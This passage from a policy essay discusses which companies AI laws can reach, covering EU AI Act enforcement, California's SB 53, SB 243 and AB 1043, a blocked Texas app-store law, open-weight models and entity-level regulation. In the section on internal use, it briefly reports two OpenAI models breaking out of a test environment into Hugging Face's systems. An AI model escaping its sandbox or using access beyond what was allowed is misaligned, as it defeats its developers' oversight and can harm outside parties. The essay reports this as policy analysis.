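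Enforcement is furthest along against model developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict market access and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

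Companies that build on a model can report its developer's failings in documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity to the office through a complaints channel, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). This lets distributors act as Kraakman's whistleblowers without making them liable for the developer's conduct. A distributor that depends on the developer may still hesitate to use the channel.

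National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems and their deployers, and many have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The EU may therefore find it easier at present to enforce a duty on a developer in San Francisco than one on a bank in a member state without a working regulator.

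The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists marking exams and sorting job applications among high-risk uses. The EU has postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. From that date, certain deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is still drafting the assessment form (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

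The Act's transparency rules sensibly make each company responsible for a step it controls. A provider must design its chatbot to tell people they are dealing with AI, and must put a machine-readable mark in generated content. A deployer must tell the public when it uses a deepfake. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, while Yicai reports that deployers had no such grace period.

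The new ban on AI systems that digitally undress people also applies to several firms at once. It covers both supplying and using such a system, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Firms therefore have less room to rely on one another to comply.

Firms that modify models are harder to classify as developers or distributors. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Williams and colleagues report that the AI Office expects very few companies to qualify.

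Computing power is a poor measure of how far a company has changed a model's safety norms. Microsoft's retraining of R1 drastically changed the model's refusals, but almost certainly took far less than a third of the computing power of the original training. Another company could remove safety training with as little computing power and stay below the one-third threshold.

Regulating everyone who modifies an AI model would be impractical. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and many of these are apparently modified versions of others. They would regulate a modifier only if its changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and regulating it would meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what the original developer's duties achieve. In any case, they expect regulators will need to make original developers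 guard against harmful modifications.

#### California and Texas

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. SB 53 does not regulate how a phone assistant responds to a distressed teenager.

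SB 243 was written for her situation. A company that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring at-risk users to crisis services. If the company knows a user is a minor, then at least every three hours it must remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

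It is unclear whether SB 243 covers a phone's built-in assistant. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts some voice-controlled speakers. Siri used to fall fairly clearly outside that definition, but an assistant that holds long conversations is harder to classify. If Siri passes a user's question to ChatGPT, lawyers could also argue over whether Apple or OpenAI is the operator.

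AB 1043 supplies information that SB 243 depends on. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth. It must then tell apps, on request, whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. An app maker that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age group, so the maker of a companion app could no longer claim not to know it. The phone maker only has to pass on a fact it can easily collect, and doesn't have to judge the app's answers. However, AB 1043 relies on whatever the account holder enters, and a child who sets up her own phone can enter a false age.

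The Texas law would demand much more from the stores, which would have to verify every user's age, link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for each download or purchase. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law on free-speech grounds nine days before it was due to take effect, comparing it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. The comparison illustrates Kraakman's concern for innocent third parties, since adults would have to prove their age to download a weather app. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit. California's age signal is less intrusive because it requires neither proof of age nor consent for each app, but it could still fail a similar challenge.

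California regulates catastrophic risks through the developer and self-harm through the chatbot's operator, so it doesn't set floors for both firms on the same risk. SB 243 resembles a floor on D alone in the model of Laufer and colleagues. It probably won't make OpenAI relax its training on self-harm, because OpenAI operates ChatGPT and faces lawsuits over users' deaths. A developer with no consumer product is more likely to relax its training, especially if it releases open weights and leaves safety to whoever builds the app.

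### Models that no channel can reach

A duty on a distributor does not affect models that never pass through its channel. The clearest case is a model that a developer uses only internally. The developer's employees can use it to write code, run experiments or train the next model without going through an app store, phone maker or office suite.

AI models can harm outsiders even when developers use them only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. No distributor was involved. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents they have had, where the EU was affected and what they changed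 afterwards.

SB 53 addresses this gap more directly than most laws. Large frontier developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the state still depends on what they choose to assess. An open letter that Uuk summarises makes a similar complaint about the AI Act, whose most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The letter urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

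Cloud companies are a partial exception, because some developers rent computers from them to train and test models. A regulator could require a cloud company to report very large training runs. But the company would be acting as a supplier of computing power rather than a distributor, and it might learn little about what the model can do. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself.

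Open-weight models running on private machines are also beyond regulators' reach. Deleting the parameters from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can't monitor these users, who can typically fine-tune the model for less than 1% of the original training cost, according to figures that Williams and colleagues cite. Someone who keeps the model at home stays hidden, but a company that puts it into a popular app is visible, and a regulator can act through the app store or the app's maker.

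In 2006, Zittrain described a similar loss of control over file-sharing. Newer services no longer needed a central website that a court could shut down, so he expected people with grievances to turn to the software's developers. For open-weight models, the equivalent point of control is the developer's decision to publish. A regulator can require testing before publication. Afterwards, it can punish misuse and help potential victims protect themselves, but it can't recall the model.

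### Regulating the developer as a company

Laboratories and private machines do not depend on a distributor, so there is a strong case for placing some duties on the developer as an organisation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that apply to a company because of its size and activities, whether or not a particular model qualifies. In the paper's example, the rules would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI.

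One proposal is to base regulatory thresholds on a company's annual spending instead of computing power. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, probably fell well below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations, yet it outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding. A computing threshold also needs a legal definition of training that settles, for example, whether to count failed runs or the computing power used to generate training data. Annual spending is easier for legislators to follow and changes less quickly.

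The main argument for regulating developers is that some risks don't come from any one model alone. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends on what else the company connects to it. Two models could also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon. Rules for app makers miss all of these risks. Banking regulators face a similar problem, since a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

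Ball and Ramakrishnan are less specific about what companies should have to do. The options range from regular public reports to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. In between, a law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent audits of the riskiest decisions.

SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to decide which companies it covers, but it also requires those companies to explain their internal governance and report on internal use. Its disclosure requirements for new models still apply only above the computing threshold, so a small but unusually capable model could be exempt.

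One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that very few firms could plausibly be at the frontier, so evasion would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for companies as well known as OpenAI or Anthropic.

If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a law covering five or ten rich companies would miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the spread of such capabilities. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and warn that restricting possession of powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

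Company-level rules also leave gaps in ordinary deployment. A $1 billion threshold would probably cover Microsoft, Google and Meta, which both develop and distribute AI, so a regulator could examine how they test a model before adding it to a search engine or messaging app. Such an examination might have uncovered Microsoft's decision to skip the joint safety review in India. But the threshold would miss a small company selling companion chatbots to teenagers, and a duty on OpenAI wouldn't require Apple to pass on a child's age.

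Regulators have the most leverage over dangerous capabilities and internal use when they regulate the developer, and over users' ages and permissions when they regulate the owner of the operating system. For conversations about self-harm, they need both a duty on the company running the assistant and a minimum standard for the developer's underlying model, because otherwise either company could leave the safeguards to the other.
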